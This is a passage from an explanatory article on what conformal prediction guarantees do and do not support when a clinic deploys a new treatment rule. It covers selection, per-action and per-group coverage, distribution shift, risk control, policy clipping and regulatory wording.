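One of their experiments closely resembles the clinic's procedure. Using hospital records with 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test patients, they predicted the length of stays in intensive care and selected patients whose intervals ended below six days. At low miss rates, the ordinary intervals contained these patients' actual stays less often than promised, while the second intervals had the right coverage. Selection can also raise coverage. In some of their drug-screening tests, ordinary sets covered the selected molecules more often than promised,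 and the correction made the sets smaller.

The second interval may no longer support the decision that led to it. For example, a certified patient's interval might widen from 205–295 days to 190–310 and no longer lie entirely above the limit. If the clinic then drops every such patient, it makes a new selection, and the α/s bound applies again to the patients who remain.

*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses both requirements together for screening problems with thousands of candidates. Its method reports only sets that meet a chosen criterion of usefulness, and it controls the false coverage rate among them. If the criterion were that the set lies above the safety limit, the method would also control the expected fraction of violations among the reported patients.

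A clinic with enough data can more simply fix the certification rule and then count violations among certified patients in separate test data. With 8 violations among 200 certified patients, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on their violation rate is about 7 percent. Coverage cannot replace this count. *Conformal Tradeoffs* points out that, for yes-or-no predictions, rules with equal coverage can differ in how often they commit to an answer and how often that answer is wrong. The limit is exact only if the rule and the error rate were chosen beforehand, which excludes picking the best of twenty rules tried on the same data. The test episodes must also represent the new policy.

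### Guarantees for each action

Withholding the new rule is also a decision, and if it is wrong, a patient can have a worse year than they would have had under the rule. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) therefore seek a guarantee for every action a decision-maker might take.

A doctor might have a set of plausible diagnoses for a patient and know how good each treatment would be under each one. The doctor chooses the treatment whose worst result across those diagnoses is best. If the set contains the true diagnosis, the patient's result is at least as good as that worst result. With ordinary 90 percent coverage, the result is worse than that for at most 10 percent of patients overall, but if only one patient in twenty has surgery, it could be worse for all the surgical patients.

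Separate calibration for each treatment is not straightforward, because the sets determine who gets which treatment. The method handles this in four steps.

1. Give each action a number λ_a. A larger number produces larger sets for the patients who get that action.
2. For each calibration patient and action, find the smallest λ_a at which the set would contain the true diagnosis.
3. To test a candidate diagnosis for a new patient, add the patient to the calibration data with that diagnosis. Then choose all the numbers together by minimizing the pinball loss, as in the method of Gibbs and colleagues.
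4. Include the candidate if the new patient's set contains it at the chosen numbers.

The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α among the patients who receive each action. If the data are independent and have no ties, the theorem of Gibbs and colleagues gives the upper limit on coverage, with actions in place of groups. With four actions and 999 calibration patients, coverage exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points for an action chosen a fifth of the time. The theorem assumes the exact minimum of the loss, whereas the software searches for that minimum with gradient steps.

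Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, at a 95 percent target. It was the only method that met the target for every action, and it made fewer critical errors than the alternatives. It recommended quarantine for 2.7 percent of patients, while the competing methods never recommended it. Its sets were only slightly larger than those of the best-known competitor, with an average of 3.37 diagnoses compared with 3.25, but both methods ruled out fewer than one diagnosis on average.

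The clinic cannot apply this theorem directly to returns, because a patient's days in range depend on the treatment, whereas an X-ray diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor does next. The guarantee also covers only a finite list of actions, and for each action it still holds only on average over the patients who receive it.

### When different patients arrive

All these claims assume that future patients resemble those in the records. In the earlier example with a common half-width of 21 days, the intervals covered 96.4 percent of returns for stable patients and 32.5 percent for volatile ones. If volatile patients grow from 10 to 40 percent of arrivals, coverage becomes

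0.6 × 96.4 + 0.4 × 32.5 ≈ 71 percent.

The mix of patients has changed, but each individual's prospects are the same. A clinic could cause such a change itself if other doctors heard about the new rule and responded by referring their hardest cases.

Reweighting the calibration episodes by context can restore average coverage. Each episode gets the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is 0.6/0.9 for stable patients and 0.4/0.1 for volatile ones. To estimate these weights, the clinic needs the features of new patients but not their outcomes. The effective sample size falls by half, and the half-width shared by both groups rises from 21 to about 58 days. Average coverage returns to 90 percent, with nearly 100 percent for stable patients and 75 percent for volatile ones. If the treatment policy also changes, the clinic multiplies these weights by the policy weights.

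The repair works only if the records contain the features that distinguish the new arrivals from the old and include enough patients of every kind that now arrives. Patients with the same features must also have the same distribution of outcomes as before. A new glucose meter that reads differently would violate this last condition even if the same people kept coming.

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026) reports a case where reweighting did not help. The study applied a tumour classifier to a different cohort and computed prediction sets with a 95 percent coverage target. Calibration by class covered 84.7 percent of patients both with and without weights. Two other conformal methods covered 85.3 and 78.0 percent.

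An operator can also try to anticipate the change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies simulated driving in which conditions such as traffic density stay constant within an episode but vary between episodes. The method forecasts the next conditions, bases its margin of error on recent forecasts and restricts the car's actions accordingly. It substantially reduced collisions, but it relies on conditions changing in a predictable pattern.

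### The size of a miss

Coverage does not depend on how far a return lies outside its interval. For a patient with an interval from 215 to 305 days, a year with 214 good days and a year with none each count as one miss.

To limit severity, the clinic has to control a loss that grows with the harm. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and co-authors published in 2024, does this for losses that can only fall as the user makes a setting more cautious. Suppose the clinic runs the new rule only if the predicted return exceeds the limit by at least λ days. A patient's loss is the number of days by which the year falls short of 200, or zero if the clinic does not run the rule. The clinic chooses the smallest λ for which

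(total loss in the calibration data + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the target,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 200 days. With 999 calibration patients and a target of one day, the total shortfall in the calibration data may be at most 800 days.

If the records came from the new rule, the expected shortfall would then be at most one day per arriving patient. If they came from the old policy, the clinic has to weight the losses. By Markov's inequality, at most 1 percent of arriving patients can both get the rule and fall 100 or more days short, whereas a marginal interval would allow up to 10 percent. Because the one-day bound averages over all arriving patients, the average shortfall among those who get the rule can be as high as five days if they are a fifth of arrivals.

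### Safety at each step

A return is a sum over the whole episode, so an episode with a good total can include a dangerous moment. A patient could have blood sugar in range for 300 days and still lose consciousness once when it drops too low.

The clinic can instead predict the lowest blood sugar reading in each month. Let Z_t be the lowest reading in month t and b_t(x) the model's prediction of it. Each calibration patient's score is the largest value of b_t(X) − Z_t over the twelve months, and q is the usual threshold for these scores. With probability at least 90 percent, all twelve of a new patient's monthly lows are at or above b_t(x) − q.

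Twelve separate 90 percent bounds would give a much weaker guarantee. If the misses were independent, 72 percent of patients would have at least one miss. Dividing the 10 percent miss rate among the months restores the guarantee, but finite bounds then require at least 119 equally weighted calibration patients, compared with nine for the worst-step score. For a new policy, the weights must make the whole sequence of monthly lows representative of that policy, and weights designed for the yearly total may not do this.

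In Tomashevskiy's terms, this is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a violation. A 90 percent interval cannot guarantee a *hard constraint*, which must hold at every step.

The clinic can also update its prediction during the year. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) estimate at each step the probability that the final return will land in a target range, and alert the user when it falls below a chosen level. They calibrate these probabilities with the same kind of percentiles as distributional conformal prediction. An early alarm could let a doctor intervene in month four rather than learn of the failure in month twelve. The alarm concerns the final return, not the danger of the next step. Guyer and Dietterich state that their guarantee is marginal and does not hold for a fixed state or calibration set.

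### Controlling the policy itself

Instead of predicting what a new policy will do, an operator can limit how far it departs from one with an acceptable record. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and an untested policy π that aims for higher reward. They combine the two by clipping:

π_β(a given x) is proportional to min( π(a given x), β·π₀(a given x) ).

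A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. In the single-decision dosing example, the doctors give the higher dose with probability 0.2 and the new rule gives it with probability 0.5. With β = 1.5, clipping reduces the higher dose's probability to 0.3 and leaves the standard dose's at 0.5. After rescaling, the patient gets the higher dose with probability 0.375.

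The method chooses β by starting at the safest value and increasing it. At each value, it weights the recorded losses to represent the clipped policy and adds a term for the new episode, which assumes the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. It stops at the last value before this weighted average exceeds α. Estimating the risk of many candidate policies and choosing the least conservative one that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

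The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record changes. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 give a bound of 14.5 percent. This assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations. The method also needs the action probabilities of both policies. Those are available for software but rarely for doctors.

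Prinster and colleagues say that this guarantee, too, holds on average over contexts and calibration data, and that it depends on the mix of contexts staying stable. A clipped policy could meet its target while most of the violations fall on a few kinds of patient.

Clipping limits how much the violation rate can rise in each context, at least when an episode has a single decision. In the example, no dose becomes more than 0.375/0.2 = 1.875 times as likely as it was under the doctors, so the violation rate for these patients can be at most 1.875 times the doctors' rate, whatever the patients' other characteristics. This is reassuring only if the doctors' violation rate for such patients was low, which an average over all patients cannot establish.

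In one experiment, a small language model proposed symbol sequences that had to satisfy constraints modelled on those of real biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept this rate near the chosen level. Moderate control, which still allowed violations in more than 60 percent of proposals, improved the best sequence found because the model wasted fewer attempts. That violation rate is reasonable for computer-generated designs but would be unacceptable for patients.

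### Which claims a marginal interval supports

The table applies to a 90 percent interval with exact weights and an unchanged mix of contexts. As before, p is a group's share of patients and s is the share certified.

| Claim before deployment | Guarantee it needs | Does the marginal interval supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of all returns will fall outside their intervals | Marginal coverage | Yes, on average over calibration sets |
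| At most 10% of arrivals will be approved and have a violation | Marginal coverage | Yes, on the same average |
| This clinic's own intervals will cover at least 90% | Calibration-conditional coverage, with a stated confidence | No; it takes a stricter threshold |
| This user's return has a 90% chance of being in the interval | Context-conditional coverage | No; without assumptions, only useless intervals can promise it unless the context recurs |
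| Coverage is 90% among patients over 70 | Group-conditional coverage | No; misses can reach α/p |
| At most 10% of approved patients will have a violation | Control of the error rate among approved cases | No; violations can reach α/s |
| Each available treatment is reliable when chosen | Action-conditional coverage | No |
| Violations will be mild on average | Control of expected loss | No |
| No step of the episode will be unsafe, with 90% probability | A bound on the worst step | No |

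### When an average is enough

Prinster and colleagues argue that an average guarantee is the natural one for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. A hospital that must adopt one dosing protocol for everyone faces this kind of decision, as does a business that can absorb a bad episode and try again. Stronger guarantees can also require wider intervals, as they did for small groups, and the usual alternative to an average guarantee is a forecast with no guarantee.

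Pooling helps only if the same party bears all the losses. *Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* (2026) uses lower bounds on profit to decide how much fertilizer to apply. Average coverage closely matched the 90 and 95 percent targets, but it varied between regions, crops and seasons. A company with farms in many regions can offset one region against another, but a farmer whose only fields are in a region where coverage is low cannot. Even the company's profits depend on the size of each loss, so controlling expected loss would suit it better than controlling coverage.

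An average guarantee can also support comparisons between policies, provided the intervals account for selection. If the clinic computes intervals for ten dosing rules and adopts the one that looks best, its choice depends on the calibration data, so the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies to the chosen rule. A Bonferroni correction, with a miss rate of 1 percent for each rule, would restore it.

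The argument for averages is weakest when the harm is irreversible and the operator can tell who faces it. Before anything is known about a patient, it is fair to put the chance of a miss at 10 percent. Once the doctor has the patient's test results, the relevant chance is that for patients with those results, and good coverage for other people does not make up for this patient having a stroke. The operator then needs evidence about the group or the approved cases, and often about severity as well. The average guarantee cannot replace that evidence, even when there isn't enough data to obtain it.

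### How medical papers and regulators describe the guarantee

Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, collected four misreadings from medical papers. The most relevant here is that conformal prediction provides individualized uncertainty. Her example was a *Nature Medicine* commentary that called for reliable advice for every patient and proposed using conformal prediction to provide it. Two other misreadings exaggerate how well the method works when the population changes. In the fourth, sceptics dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version guarantees only average coverage, and so overlook the methods for groups and classes.

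Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, calling the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision-makers' goals "murky".

Similar wording still appears in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), a lung cancer study, which argues that a clinical model must convey how much confidence its prediction warrants "for the individual patient" and presents conformal prediction as the answer. Its practical advice is more careful, since it recommends closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment when the set contains both outcomes. By contrast, *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), a chemistry paper, correctly warns that a model can cover drug-like compounds too often and environmental contaminants too rarely while its overall figures look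 valid.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, suggests collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. It gives race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft also refers to subgroup analyses and to studies that quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. A manufacturer that reported only 90 percent coverage across all patients would not show whether the device benefits these groups similarly. Reporting coverage for each demographic group would provide more of this evidence, but it could still miss shortfalls like those in the Alzheimer's audit.
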